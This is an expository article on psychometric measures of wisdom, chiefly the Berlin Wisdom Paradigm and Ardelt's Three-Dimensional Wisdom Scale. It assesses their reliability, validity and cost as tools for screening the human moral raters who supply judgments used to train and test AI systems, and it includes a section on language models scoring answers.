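# Psychometric measures of wisdom and their use for screening moral raters

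## What wisdom tests measure and what a moral rater does

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines wisdom as sound judgment in complex situations. A wise person knows the limits of their own knowledge, considers other people's perspectives, and weighs competing interests with a common good in mind. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) dates the start of serious psychological research on wisdom to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Several research groups have since built tests that give a person a wisdom score. These scores may have a new use in AI development. Developers train and test AI systems partly on the moral judgments of paid people. If some people judge better than others, developers have a reason to hire them, and a wisdom test might help identify them.

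### The work of a moral rater

Companies and research teams pay moral raters to judge or label moral content in data for training or testing AI systems. In *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), moral raters saw a picture and several actions that someone might take in the scene. For each action, they answered the question "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?" on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable). Nearly every one of the 21,977 scenarios had three raters, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the mean rating.

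An invented text-only item might read: "Rosa's brother has lost his job and has asked her to keep it from their parents. Their father is about to lend him the deposit for a flat. Rosa tells their father." One moral rater thinks of the father's savings and gives a 5. Another thinks of the brother's request for secrecy and gives a 2. A third wonders whether Rosa spoke to her brother first, cannot find out, and settles on 4. The data include only the mean rating, 3.67, and none of the raters' reasoning.

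Park and colleagues collected their ratings to test models, but such judgments are also used to train them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes an early and very large case, in which researchers used 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations to train a model named Delphi to answer moral questions. All of the judgments originally came from crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online).

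Park and colleagues measured agreement among English speakers in the United States and Britain using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They obtained .74 for the acceptability ratings, which is fairly high, but agreement among these raters does not make a rating correct. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), which had three people label each item, describes the majority label as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". Moral raters also disagree systematically. In the experiments of *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a text classifier predicted individual labels better when it took account of who had supplied each one. Averaging the labels of any three careful people would cancel most slips of attention but not these systematic differences, so the choice of moral raters affects what a model learns.

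Some research teams already give their moral raters psychological tests. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a hate-speech dataset, records its raters' scores on a personality inventory and a moral values questionnaire as background information, because such traits may bias the labels. A wisdom screen would go further and admit only people who score above a cut-off.

### Two families of test

On a self-report scale, people rate how true statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem" are of them, and their score is the sum or average of the ratings. In a performance measure, people respond aloud or in writing to a problem, such as what a person could consider and do after realizing, looking back, that they have not achieved what they once wanted to achieve. Trained coders then score the responses against fixed criteria. Glück (2017), in *Measuring Wisdom*, traces the two kinds of measure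 to two ideas of what wisdom is. Self-report scales treat it as an attitude or personality trait, while performance measures treat it as a competence that shows in how well someone handles a problem.

A questionnaire is easy to give and score, and it costs much less than a performance measure. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, trained ten students as coders for a single performance problem and, to save money, transcribed the interviews of only 94 of their 170 participants.

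Self-report also has a weakness specific to wisdom. Wise people should be more aware of their own faults, so they may well describe themselves less favorably than foolish people do. Scores on the self-report scales Glück compares fall almost entirely in the upper half of the possible range, while scores on the performance measure fall in the lower half. She attributes this to most people not being very good at evaluating themselves on positive qualities.

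Performance measures avoid this problem but have others. *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels*, a review, objects that these measures come close to equating wisdom with cognitive ability and neglect "good morality", which would be a serious omission in a test for moral raters. They also require people to produce a wise response, whereas a moral rater usually only has to evaluate what is shown. Glück's group tried and failed to develop wisdom tests with ready-made answers, and the attempts suggested to her that many more people can pick the wisest answer from a list than can come up with it themselves. If she is right, screening with a performance measure could exclude applicants who would have rated well.

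Psychologists also distinguish general from personal wisdom. *Wisdom and Well-Being* (Zacher and Staudinger, 2018) defines general wisdom as insight into life at large, where one has no personal stake, and personal wisdom as insight into one's own life and problems. Glück considers it an open question whether someone can be a very good adviser yet very unwise about their own affairs. The question matters here because Rosa is a stranger to the people who judge her, so a moral rater's work is closer to general wisdom, while the self-report scales that Glück and colleagues examined all measure personal wisdom. There is also a performance measure of personal wisdom, the Bremen Wisdom Paradigm, in which people answer questions about themselves as a friend. The distinction between general and personal wisdom is therefore not the same as the one between performance and self-report measures.

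Four tests are a developer's main options. The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm (BWP), which Paul Baltes and his coworkers developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, is a performance measure of general wisdom that scores spoken answers to life problems on five criteria. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (3D-WS) is a 39-item self-report scale with cognitive, reflective and affective dimensions, the last of which concerns compassion. The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) is a self-report scale based on a proposed neurobiological model of wisdom. The version in *Women and Men Differ in Relative Strengths in Wisdom Profiles* has 24 items in six subscales. Igor Grossmann's research group developed situated wise-reasoning tests. The best known, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS), has people recall one recent conflict and answer 21 items about how they reasoned in it.

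### How psychologists judge a test

Most of the evidence about these tests consists of correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its square is the shared variance, the proportion of the spread in one score that the other accounts for. Glück reports a correlation of r = .25 between the 3D-WS and the BWP in a sample of 94 Austrians, so the two tests share about 6% of their variance (.25 × .25 = .0625). If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half on one test has a 58% chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

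Reliability is the consistency of a score, and there are several kinds because a score can be inconsistent in several ways. Consistency across items is the province of Cronbach's alpha (no relation to Krippendorff's). In its standardized form it depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r̄:

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

*A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, a study of a mental-health app, reports an alpha of .80 for all 24 items of the SD-WISE but only .45 for the subscale on prosocial behavior. Much of the higher figure is due to the number of items. By the formula for alpha, 24 items need an average correlation of only about .14 with each other to reach .80, so a scale can have a respectable alpha even when its items are only weakly related.

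Scores on performance measures may also depend on who assigns them, so two coders score the same responses independently and the researchers correlate the results. In the BWP data of Glück and colleagues, these correlations ranged from .47 to .72 depending on the criterion. The lowest was for life-span contextualism, meaning attention to how a person's age and circumstances alter a problem. Averaging the two coders' scores increases reliability. If the scores correlate at .47, their average has a reliability of about .64 by the standard formula 2r / (1 + r).

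A test-retest correlation compares the scores of the same people on two occasions. Ardelt found a high correlation of .85 for the 3D-WS over ten months. A test with stable scores may still measure the wrong thing, and people with stable questionnaire scores may not be equally wise about every problem. When Glück's group had coders score interviews about difficult events in people's lives, the wisdom scores for two events from the same person correlated at only about .30. Such inconsistency would matter a good deal in a moral rater, who works through many items on many subjects.

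Factor analysis uses the correlations among many items to find a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors. Each item has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If two items have only one factor in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of .7 and .6 imply a correlation of .42. If answers to "I take time to reflect on my thoughts" correlate with answers to other items about reflection, but hardly at all with answers to "I have trouble making decisions", the analysis will separate a factor for reflection from a factor for decisiveness. The researcher chooses these names. If some people flatter themselves more than others on every item, that tendency will also produce a factor, and the arithmetic alone can't distinguish it from wisdom.

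This is why a test also needs construct validity, the degree to which it measures the quality it is named after. One part of construct validity is convergent validity, which means that tests of the same quality correlate strongly. The correlation of .25 between the 3D-WS and the BWP is poor by that standard. Another part is discriminant validity, which means that a test does not just measure some other quality under a new name. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997) examined this in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance* by giving 125 people three wisdom problems and 33 scales of intelligence, personality and qualities in between. If the intelligence scales had predicted the wisdom scores almost perfectly, a separate wisdom test would have had little point.

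A test's criterion validity is its correlation with an independent sign of success, called the criterion. Glück and Weststrate observe that everyone can recognize expert firefighting, because the fire comes under control safely and efficiently. Wisdom has no such agreed outcome, so researchers have mostly relied on wisdom nominees, people whom someone else has named as wise. Glück and colleagues found theirs through newspaper and radio appeals in the Austrian province of Carinthia, which brought in 82 nominations and 47 participants. Of these nominees, 38.3% had a university degree, against 8.5% of a comparison group of similar age and gender. The researchers had to adjust for education and vocabulary, since otherwise a test that only rewarded schooling would have appeared to detect wisdom. Glück adds that some people nominate a near-stranger who once told them something that changed their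 life, which may have had little to do with the nominee's wisdom.

### Research use and selection use

Measurement error matters more when a wisdom test screens individual applicants than when a psychologist uses it to compare the average scores of wisdom nominees and other people. An error that hardly affects the averages can decide whether an applicant passes. The typical error in an individual score is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) multiplied by √(1 − reliability), or about 0.39 standard deviations when the reliability is .85. In the mean of 47 people, the same error is less than 0.06. The affective dimension of the 3D-WS had an alpha of only .61 in the Carinthian sample, so the individual error there would be about 0.62 standard deviations, enough to move many applicants across a cut-off.

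Job applicants also have different motives from research participants. The Carinthian participants received €70 for completing both sessions, regardless of how wise they sounded. Researchers often try to keep the stakes low. In *Do Students with Varying Academic Ability Benefit Equally from Personal Qualities?*, a self-report study, they tried to limit flattering answers by guaranteeing students that the results would be anonymous and the answers used only for research. An employer cannot offer that guarantee, because it uses the scores to decide who gets the work. Self-report scores already cluster in the upper half of the range, so a few more generous answers could move an applicant past many others.

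Education researchers have examined this problem with other personal qualities. Duckworth and Yeager (2015), in *Measurement Matters*, identified serious challenges in measuring self-control, grit and similar qualities for educational policy and practice. Duckworth had found that scores on her 12-item grit scale correlated with people's accomplishments, but in a story on KUER (2015), a Utah public radio station, she saw "serious limitations" in using such questions to hold schools to account, including the danger that educators would press students to misrepresent themselves. Yeager said in a statement from the American Educational Research Association (AERA) that researchers developed the measures for purposes other than deciding whether to hire, promote or fire school staff.

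Using a wisdom test for screening changes the population as well as the purpose. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, which covers a quite different field, states that a scale's reliability and validity depend on the population being tested. The Carinthian nominees were on average 61 years old and had nothing to gain from a high score. A developer could rely on Ardelt's .85 to set a cut-off only if a comparable figure were found among people applying for the job.

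## The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm

The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm (BWP) is based on an analogy between wisdom and expertise. Paul Baltes and his coworkers in Berlin proposed that a person can be an expert on life in much the same way that a chess master is an expert on chess. A chess master has broad and deep knowledge of the game, acquired over years of deliberate practice. Psychologists usually study such knowledge by asking the expert to think aloud while working on a problem. Glück traces their proposal to earlier research on dialectical thinking (thinking that works through contradictions) and on forms of reasoning that develop after childhood.

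Ursula Staudinger and colleagues define wisdom as "expert-level knowledge and judgment in the fundamental pragmatics of life". In *Wisdom. A metaheuristic (pragmatic) to orchestrate mind and virtue toward excellence* (2000), Baltes and Staudinger later added that this knowledge concerns personal and collective well-being together. The fundamental pragmatics are matters that every human life involves, such as death, the influence of culture, differences between people, and deciding how to live and what to make of it afterwards. Glück's examples are facing mortality, resolving moral dilemmas, and balancing intimacy with autonomy. Because the test's subject matter includes moral dilemmas, a developer has some reason to consider it first.

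Baltes knew that outsiders might find the project presumptuous. In *Wisdom as Orchestration of Mind and Virtue* (2004), a book he was still preparing, he wrote that he wanted his conception of wisdom to be close enough to the older conception for philosophers and humanists to see themselves as part of the work. He conceded that a psychologist who relies on data might fail at this.

### From a spoken answer to a score

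A BWP session starts with practice in thinking aloud, followed by warm-up tasks about the life problems of a fictitious person. The interviewer then presents the test problem. In the 1997 study, Staudinger and colleagues used three: a good friend telephones to say that he or she has decided to commit suicide, a person has never achieved goals he or she once had, and a 14-year-old girl wants to move out of the family home at once. Evidence-Based Wisdom's *The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm* (2015) gives a similar example, in which a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. The interviewer always asks what one should consider and do, and participants talk for as long as they like.

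The problems are only a sentence or two long and leave out nearly everything an adviser would want to know. To give a sensible answer, a participant has to think of the possible circumstances without help.

The researchers transcribe the recording and check the transcript against the tape. Ten coders then score it, two for each of five criteria. ("Criterion" here means a scoring standard, not the independent sign of success in "criterion validity".) Each coder learns only one criterion and practices on old transcripts until coder and trainer agree. This division of labor makes it harder for a good impression on one criterion to leak into the score on another. Coders compare each response with an ideal one instead of ranking the responses against each other, and they give it a number from 1 to 7, where 7 is a close match. The wisdom score W for one problem is the mean of all ten numbers:

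W = (1/10) Σ (x₁ + x₂), summed over the five criteria,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two coders' scores on a criterion. With several problems, the researchers average again.

### One answer through the five criteria

Suppose that an applicant gives this invented answer to the problem of the 14-year-old:

> "I'd find out what happened this week. At that age it's often a row over a phone or a boyfriend that blows over, but sometimes somebody in the house is hurting her, and then she has to be out tonight. So I'd talk to her alone first. If she's safe, maybe she could spend two weeks at her aunt's, and then everyone sits down again. If she were eighteen I'd help her pack. Her parents will say a family belongs under one roof. I can see why they'd say that, though I'd put her safety first."

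*Factual knowledge* covers human nature, lifelong development, relationships, and how much people vary in these. The applicant knows that the same demand can come from a passing quarrel or from violence, but says little else about adolescence. The coders give the answer 5 and 4 on this criterion.

*Procedural knowledge* concerns strategies for dealing with life problems. The plan to talk to the girl alone, arrange a short stay with a relative and hold a second family meeting is usable, and both coders give it a 5.

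Under *life-span contextualism* (attention to age and circumstances), the remark about an eighteen-year-old counts, but the applicant does not consider the parents' situation or the times they live in. One of the top answers in the 1997 study mentioned the times, saying that 14-year-old girls are more grown up than they were twenty years earlier. One coder gives the applicant 4 for comparing ages, while the other considers the comparison thin and gives 2.

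*Value relativism* means knowing and accepting that people and cultures have different priorities. The applicant understands the parents' view without adopting it, and gets 4 and 3. Glück and colleagues print a model answer for this criterion in which the speaker denies that either side in a marital conflict is ever "right". A moral rater with this attitude might choose labels closer to the middle of the scale.

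*Recognition and management of uncertainty* requires a person to see that life is unpredictable and deal with that constructively. The applicant asks before advising, but doesn't consider whether staying at the aunt's could make matters worse. Both coders give a score of 3.

| Criterion | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Procedural knowledge | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
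| Life-span contextualism | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Value relativism | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Wisdom score | | | 3.8 |

A score of 3.8 is just below the middle of the scale, but it is respectable because most people score in the lower half. If the stricter coder on contextualism had given a 4, the total would have been 4.0.

None of the criteria concerns whether the girl should move out, so two applicants could reach opposite verdicts and both score 6. In one of the top answers to the suicide problem that Staudinger and colleagues print, the speaker allows that suicide is conceivable under some conditions, but holds that no one should be easily released from life and that people should have to "fight" for their death. Both this view and its opposite are controversial. The coders scored how the speaker thought about the problem. Moral raters have to supply verdicts, and the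 BWP gives no direct evidence of how good those verdicts are.

### Agreement and cost

Glück and colleagues thought coder agreement in their 2013 Austrian study was low compared with earlier studies, and suspected that students, even when carefully trained, make poorer coders than middle-aged academics. But a comparison with the 1997 Berlin study by Staudinger and colleagues shows little sign of such a gap. Staudinger and colleagues measured coder agreement with Cronbach's alpha, treating coders as items, and reported values from .57 to .89 with a mean of .71. The Austrian correlations of .47 to .72 convert to alphas of about .64 to .84, which are within the Berlin range.

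The total score is more reliable than its parts because the five criteria overlap a good deal. Someone who talks knowledgeably about why people fail to reach their goals, for example, will usually also mention that age makes a difference. In the Austrian study, correlations between the criteria ranged from .39 to .76 and averaged .54, which gives the total score an alpha of .85. The scores in that sample had a standard deviation of about one point, so this reliability leaves a typical error of about 0.4 points. The invented applicant's 3.8 could easily have been 3.4 or 4.2.

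An alpha from a single problem also doesn't show how the same person would handle a different one. The Berlin study used three problems and reached an alpha of .93, but this took three times the work. Training took about six hours per coder, or some 60 hours for all ten, before the actual scoring began. Each coder then scored 375 transcripts (three answers from each of 125 people), for a total of 3,750 scores. Each coder received DM 1,800, or DM 144 per participant for all ten coders, while each participant received DM 75. The Austrian team, which scored one answer per person, paid its ten coders €300 each, or about €32 per participant in total. These figures exclude the cost of interviewing and transcription.

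A developer with 1,000 applicants and three problems would need 30,000 readings under the same procedure. At five minutes per reading, which is a guess and probably too low, coding would take 2,500 hours. The Berlin framework allows written answers, but they would save only the time spent on interviewing and transcription.

### What intelligence, personality and thinking style explain

An expensive test should measure something that cheaper tests miss. Staudinger and colleagues could check whether the wisdom test did by comparing it with their 33 other scales in three domains. The intelligence tests covered logical reasoning, speed, vocabulary and practical knowledge. The personality scales included openness to experience and psychological-mindedness, which is interest in other people's needs and motives. The remaining scales measured creativity, social intelligence and thinking styles, which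 lie between personality and intelligence. The participants were aged 19 to 87 and included students, farmers, civil servants and people out of work.

As the researchers expected, wisdom scores depended less on intelligence than on the other two domains. After correction for multiple comparisons, 11 of the 33 scales correlated significantly with the wisdom score. The correlation was highest for openness (.42), and it was .37 for creativity, .34 for vocabulary and .29 for logical reasoning. Two thinking styles had negative correlations of similar size: the "oligarchic" style (−.38), in which people feel torn between competing goals, and the "conservative" style (−.36), in which they keep to existing rules and avoid ambiguity. "Conservative" here does not refer to political affiliation.

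Intelligence alone explained 16% of the variance in wisdom scores, personality alone 30%, and the scales in between 40%. These figures overlap because, for example, open people also tend to be creative. To separate them, the researchers kept the ten best predictors, entered them by domain in every possible order, and recorded how much each domain added when it came last. Together the ten predictors explained 40% of the variance. Creativity and thinking styles accounted for 15% that no other domain shared. Intelligence and personality each added a unique 2%, which was not statistically significant, and two or three domains shared the remaining 21%.

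This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that the BWP is an intelligence test under another name. Glück and colleagues found even less overlap with intelligence in Austria, where the BWP correlated at .10 with inductive reasoning and .13 with vocabulary. The Berlin team cautioned, however, that they had used a simple two-part model of intelligence, and that a wider set of tests might have predicted wisdom scores better. They also noted that most of their personality and thinking-style scores came from questionnaires, and that performance measures of the same qualities might have correlated more strongly with the wisdom score.

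With all 33 scales in the equation, the explained share rose to 51%, which left 49% over. The true remainder is probably larger. With 33 predictors and only 125 people, a regression will explain about 27% of the variance on average even if every predictor is noise. The usual correction is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of people and k the number of predictors. It reduces 51% to about 33%, so the familiar scales may account for only a third of what the BWP measures.

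The variance that the 33 scales left unexplained is partly measurement error and need not reflect wisdom. The researchers therefore tried to predict scores on each wisdom problem from the other two after accounting for the scales. The other two problems explained a further 24% of the variance for the problem about unachieved goals and 25% for the family problem, so something the scales do not capture affects how people answer more than one problem. For the suicide problem, they added only 7%. Advising a suicidal caller may require knowledge that has little to do with advising a teenager, in which case the results of a wisdom screen would depend on which problem the developer chose.

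People's scores could also carry over from one problem to another for reasons other than wisdom. The three problems had the same format and the same coders, and a talkative person has more chances to touch on each criterion. The team counted the words in every response but did not include word count among the 33 predictors.

### Clinical psychologists and people nominated as wise

If the BWP measures expertise about life, people who deal with life problems for a living should do well on it. The Berlin group compared professions in two studies, in 1992 and 1994, and the second concentrated on clinical psychologists. According to Staudinger and colleagues, people with training and practice in a human-service profession scored higher. The expected group differences remained when the researchers controlled for verbal ability.

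This result has several possible explanations. Years of listening to clients may teach psychologists a good deal about life, or people who already think a lot about others may be more likely to become psychologists. It is also possible that the criteria, which psychologists wrote, reward a psychologist's way of talking. Clinical training encourages people to mention context, respect a client's values and avoid flat predictions, and three of the five criteria reward roughly these habits. A coder will give credit for contextualism to an applicant who says that the answer "depends on her developmental stage", but might give none to a grandmother who says "she's fourteen, for heaven's sake", though she may have had the same thought. Controlling for vocabulary does not remove this problem, since a person can know many words without having learned to talk like a therapist.

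The Berlin group had two pieces of evidence against the charge. Evidence-Based Wisdom describes a 1995 study in which a panel of journalists nominated people they considered wise, and the nominees outscored people no one had nominated. Staudinger and colleagues add that the nominations were independent of the Berlin definition and that nominees regularly performed in the highest range. The second piece of evidence is a correlation of .79 between the BWP scores of responses and laypeople's ratings of how wise the same responses were. The shared variance is about 62%, so untrained readers largely recognized the same answers as wise.

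The lay ratings make it unlikely that the criteria reflect only psychologists' idea of wisdom. They are weaker evidence that the people who gave the answers were wise, because the lay readers saw only the transcripts and may have been as easily swayed by fluent, balanced talk as the coders. Nominations by journalists may have a similar bias, because journalists tend to meet people who express themselves well in public. In the Austrian study, where members of the public made the nominations, the nominees' lead on the BWP became only marginally significant once the researchers controlled for education and vocabulary.

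### Ardelt's objection and the reply

Monika Ardelt made a more basic objection in 2004. In the abstract of her critique, reproduced in Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System*, she argues that the term "wisdom" should apply to wise persons and not to expert knowledge, and that the Berlin group's own results confirm that their paradigm mainly assesses intellectual knowledge. Glück explains that everyone knows many wise things from proverbs and maxims, but this knowledge becomes wisdom only when people have realized it in their own lives and act on it. For example, a man could score well by telling an interviewer that a teenager's anger usually passes, then shout at his daughter the same evening. On Ardelt's account, a certain kind of personality leads people to learn from experience, so a test of wisdom should measure that personality.

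Baltes and Ute Kunzmann replied in the same year. According to Glück, they argued that wisdom involves more than cognition, but that competence is at its core and is what a measure should capture. In his book, Baltes gives another reason for not tying wisdom to persons. When people in the West are discussing who is wise, they suggest Gandhi, Lincoln or Golda Meir, but someone usually brings up the candidate's faults as the discussion continues. Baltes thought the ideal might be so high that no "flesh-and-blood person" meets it. If so, a psychologist who reserved the word for wise persons would have nobody to study, but coders could still judge how close an answer comes to the ideal.

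Baltes also didn't think that knowing the proverbs was enough. They contradict each other, as in "clothes make the man" and "don't judge a book by its cover." A person has to see which one fits the case, and a BWP problem tests that to some extent. It can't test whether the person would act on the insight, so Ardelt's objection stands on that point. In the 1997 study, all three problems were hypothetical, and no one observed what the participants did in their own families.

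The disagreement is partly about methods. Glück reports that when student coders scored the same interviews about difficult life events on both Ardelt's and the Berlin group's conceptions of wisdom, the two sets of scores correlated at .72, far above the correlation between the two tests.

How much the objection matters depends on how the score is used. Someone choosing a guardian for a child would want a wise person, but a developer wants good judgments about strangers such as Rosa. A moral rater who sees Rosa's situation clearly can do the job even if she gets on very badly with her own brother. Developers should still take Ardelt's argument seriously, because her distinction between having an insight and living by it applies in a small way to rating. The BWP shows what people can produce in an interview, with one problem in front of them and as much time as they want. A moral rater judges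 hundreds of items quickly, often for modest pay, and by the four-hundredth she may make little use of knowledge she could call up for an interviewer.

### Scoring answers with language models

Language models could remove most of the cost of coding if they scored answers as trained coders do. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on BWP answers as of October 2026. In the closest work, *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024) used language models, including GPT-4, to classify accounts that 347 Canadian and American adults wrote about a conflict at work. The models coded the accounts for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for a compromise, and the paper compared their results with those of expert human coders.

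Agreement was above 80%, and the median Cohen's kappa among the best models was .80. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, an observed 80% gives a kappa of .60, so .80 is a strong result. The two best classifiers did somewhat less well on intellectual humility, the category closest to the BWP's criterion of uncertainty.

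Models have also done well at scoring other open-ended tests. In *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, they scored answers about what other people think and feel with an average accuracy above 90%. On most items they agreed with the lead coder better than two trained humans did. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, a conference paper on school students' evaluations of scientific evidence, reports kappas of .731 to .754 for GPT-4o when it had a detailed scoring guide and example answers. When the researchers removed human oversight and the context in the prompts, kappa fell to −.051, slightly worse than chance. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, but a developer would still have to check agreement for its own problems and prompts.

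BWP answers are probably harder to score than most of this material, because deciding whether a writer mentions a compromise is simpler than rating how close a rambling answer comes to an ideal on a seven-point scale. Disagreement between human coders also limits what comparing a model with them can show. In Austria, two coders' ratings of life-span contextualism correlated at only .47. With that level of agreement, even a model that scored every answer perfectly could correlate at most about .69 with either coder (the square root of .47) and about .80 with their average. A developer who saw a correlation of .65 on that criterion could not easily tell whether the model was poor or whether it was excellent and the coders were unreliable.

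*Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) describes an older style of automation that doesn't use a language model. The program searches transcribed answers to dilemmas for linguistic markers of wisdom, combines them using 21 rules drawn from the literature, and gives each wisdom score a confidence estimate. Anyone can inspect these rules, but they depend directly on wording, so the grandmother who says "for heaven's sake" would probably score lower with this program than with a human coder. A language model may interpret her answer more accurately, but if its developers tune it to reproduce coders' scores, it will learn any preference those coders have for the way psychologists talk.

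## Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale

Ardelt's test treats wisdom as a personal quality that develops over time. *Exploring the Wisdom Structure* (García-Campayo, del Hoyo and colleagues, 2018) describes its three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is the ability to understand what life's events mean, including the ambiguity of human nature and the limits of knowledge. The reflective dimension is the ability to take different perspectives, overcome self-centeredness, and avoid blaming others for one's circumstances. The affective dimension is sympathy and compassion for others, and the absence of indifference or hostility toward them.

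Ardelt thinks that the reflective dimension supports the other two. People who see everything through their own grievances will misread events and have little sympathy for anyone who annoys them. For example, a moral rater whose own brother once cheated their parents would need the reflective dimension to notice that she is judging her own brother instead of Rosa's. Ardelt also holds that wisdom requires all three dimensions, so a clever cynic, who lacks the affective dimension, is not wise, and neither is a kind but gullible person, who lacks the cognitive one.

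### From 132 items to a score

Ardelt published the scale in 2003, in *Empirical Assessment of a Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale*. She tested 132 candidate items on 180 adults aged 52 and over and kept 39, of which 14 are cognitive, 12 reflective and 13 affective. Most of them came from older questionnaires, one dating from 1937, on qualities such as dogmatism, tolerance of ambiguity, resentment, perspective-taking and empathy.

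Each item has five possible answers, which run from "definitely true of myself" to "not true of myself" for 24 items and from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" for the other 15. Each answer earns 1 to 5 points. Respondents earn 5 points for fully agreeing with a wise statement, such as "Sometimes I feel a real compassion for everyone", or fully rejecting an unwise one, such as "People are either good or bad". Psychologists call the unwise statements reversed items.

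Suppose that an invented applicant named Martin answers six of the items, which the table gives in paraphrase:

| Dimension | Statement | Martin's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | People are good or bad, with nothing in between | Strongly disagrees | 5 |
| Cognitive | Knowing a lot about what one can't change does no good | Disagrees | 4 |
| Reflective | He tries to see every side of a problem | Agrees | 4 |
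| Reflective | Things often go wrong for him without his being to blame | Strongly disagrees | 5 |
| Affective | Unhappy people who pity themselves annoy him | Agrees | 2 |
| Affective | He sometimes feels compassion for everybody | Agrees | 4 |

Martin averages 4.5 on the cognitive items, 4.5 on the reflective items and 3.0 on the affective items, for an overall score of 4.0. In the Austrian study by Glück and colleagues, wisdom nominees averaged 3.82 on the full scale and the comparison group averaged 3.60.

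Martin's total score does not show that his compassion score was modest. Ardelt's theory requires all three dimensions, but averaging lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. A developer could follow the theory more closely by setting a minimum score for each dimension, but each dimension's score would then have to be reliable enough to use on its own.

### Wisdom by disagreement

Only eight of the 39 items are wise statements, five of them reflective and three affective. The other 31, including all 14 cognitive items, are unwise. Glück and colleagues explain that the reversed wording is meant to reduce flattering answers, since most people will agree that they look at all sides of a problem. It may not eliminate such answers, since one later study still found weak correlations with socially desirable responding. The imbalance may also come from the items' origin, since questionnaires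 on dogmatism or resentment consist largely of dogmatic or resentful statements.

Because so many items are reversed, people who tend to disagree with whatever they read get higher scores. Someone who fully rejected all 39 statements would get 5 points for each of the 31 unwise ones and 1 point for each of the eight wise ones, for a mean of 163/39, or about 4.18. That is well above the average nominee's score. Mild disagreement with every statement would give a mean of 3.59, almost exactly the average of the Austrian comparison group.

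A harder problem is that even sincere and attentive respondents can reject an unwise statement without holding a wise view. Glück and colleagues illustrate this with the item about things going wrong. Some people reject it because they accept their share of the blame, but others may reject it because they think nothing ever goes wrong for them. Martin could have answered 5 for either reason. Similarly, a woman who denies that needy people annoy her may feel for them or hardly notice them.

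The affective subscale gives some evidence that this happens. Its alpha of .61 in Austria is low for 13 items and implies an average correlation of only about .11 between them, compared with about .17 for the cognitive items and .22 for the reflective ones. No single item was responsible for the low alpha. Exploratory factor analyses by Glück and colleagues suggested at least three factors: dislike of people, indifference to their problems, and the three positive items. If contempt and compassion were opposite ends of one dimension, all 13 items should have formed a single factor.

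People also tend to answer similarly worded statements in similar ways, so the wording may have produced part of this separation. Three items are weak evidence for a separate factor. On either explanation, the affective score is a poor measure of compassion, which may be the dimension a developer most wants in a moral rater.

A developer might still use the scale to screen out unwise applicants. Its 31 unwise statements let people admit to rigid thinking, self-pity or contempt for others, so it may identify unwise people better than it separates the wise from the ordinary. If so, a low cut-off would be easier to defend than a high one. But this would only work if applicants admitted to these traits while trying to get the job.

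### Reliability and Ardelt's evidence of validity

Ardelt reported alphas of .71 to .85 for the three dimensions, and the full scale had an alpha of .86 in Austria. She also reported a retest correlation of .85 over ten months. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell curve and a developer uses the scale to admit the top quarter of raters, only about 72% of those who pass would be in the top quarter again ten months later.

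As evidence of the scale's validity, Ardelt found that people with high scores also reported a greater sense of mastery over their lives and more purpose, forgiveness and well-being. They reported less depression, economic pressure and fear of death. Her theory predicts this, since people who see life clearly and have let go of their resentments should cope better.

However, the same pattern could appear in people without much wisdom. A person who is healthy, secure and fairly cheerful can easily deny that things often go wrong through no fault of her own. Someone who lost a job in a factory closure may agree with that statement because it is true of them. Economic pressure could therefore lower a person's score without making her less wise.

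Some of the correlations may also arise because the questionnaires contain nearly the same items. García-Campayo and colleagues found that a short form of the scale explained between 21% and 50% of the variance in purpose in life, boredom, mood and difficulty regulating emotions, and that the reflective dimension contributed most. But one reflective item is about getting too worked up to think of ways to deal with a problem, and the questionnaire on emotions has an item about being unable to concentrate when upset. We can learn little about wisdom from a strong correlation between two such measures. In Austria, the 3D-WS correlated at .63 with people's ratings of how well they handle their own emotions, but at only .58 and .26 with the two other self-report wisdom scales.

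An Australian thesis points to a similar weakness. The 3D-WS correlated at .34 with both another wisdom scale and crystallized intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary. Its correlation with the wisdom scale should have been clearly higher. The overlap with knowledge may vary between samples, since the 3D-WS correlated with vocabulary at only .14 in Austria.

Wisdom nominees provide a more independent check. In Austria, they scored 0.22 points higher than the comparison group on the 3D-WS, or a little over half a standard deviation. Unlike their lead on the BWP, this difference hardly changed when Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary. The groups still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen comparison participant about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

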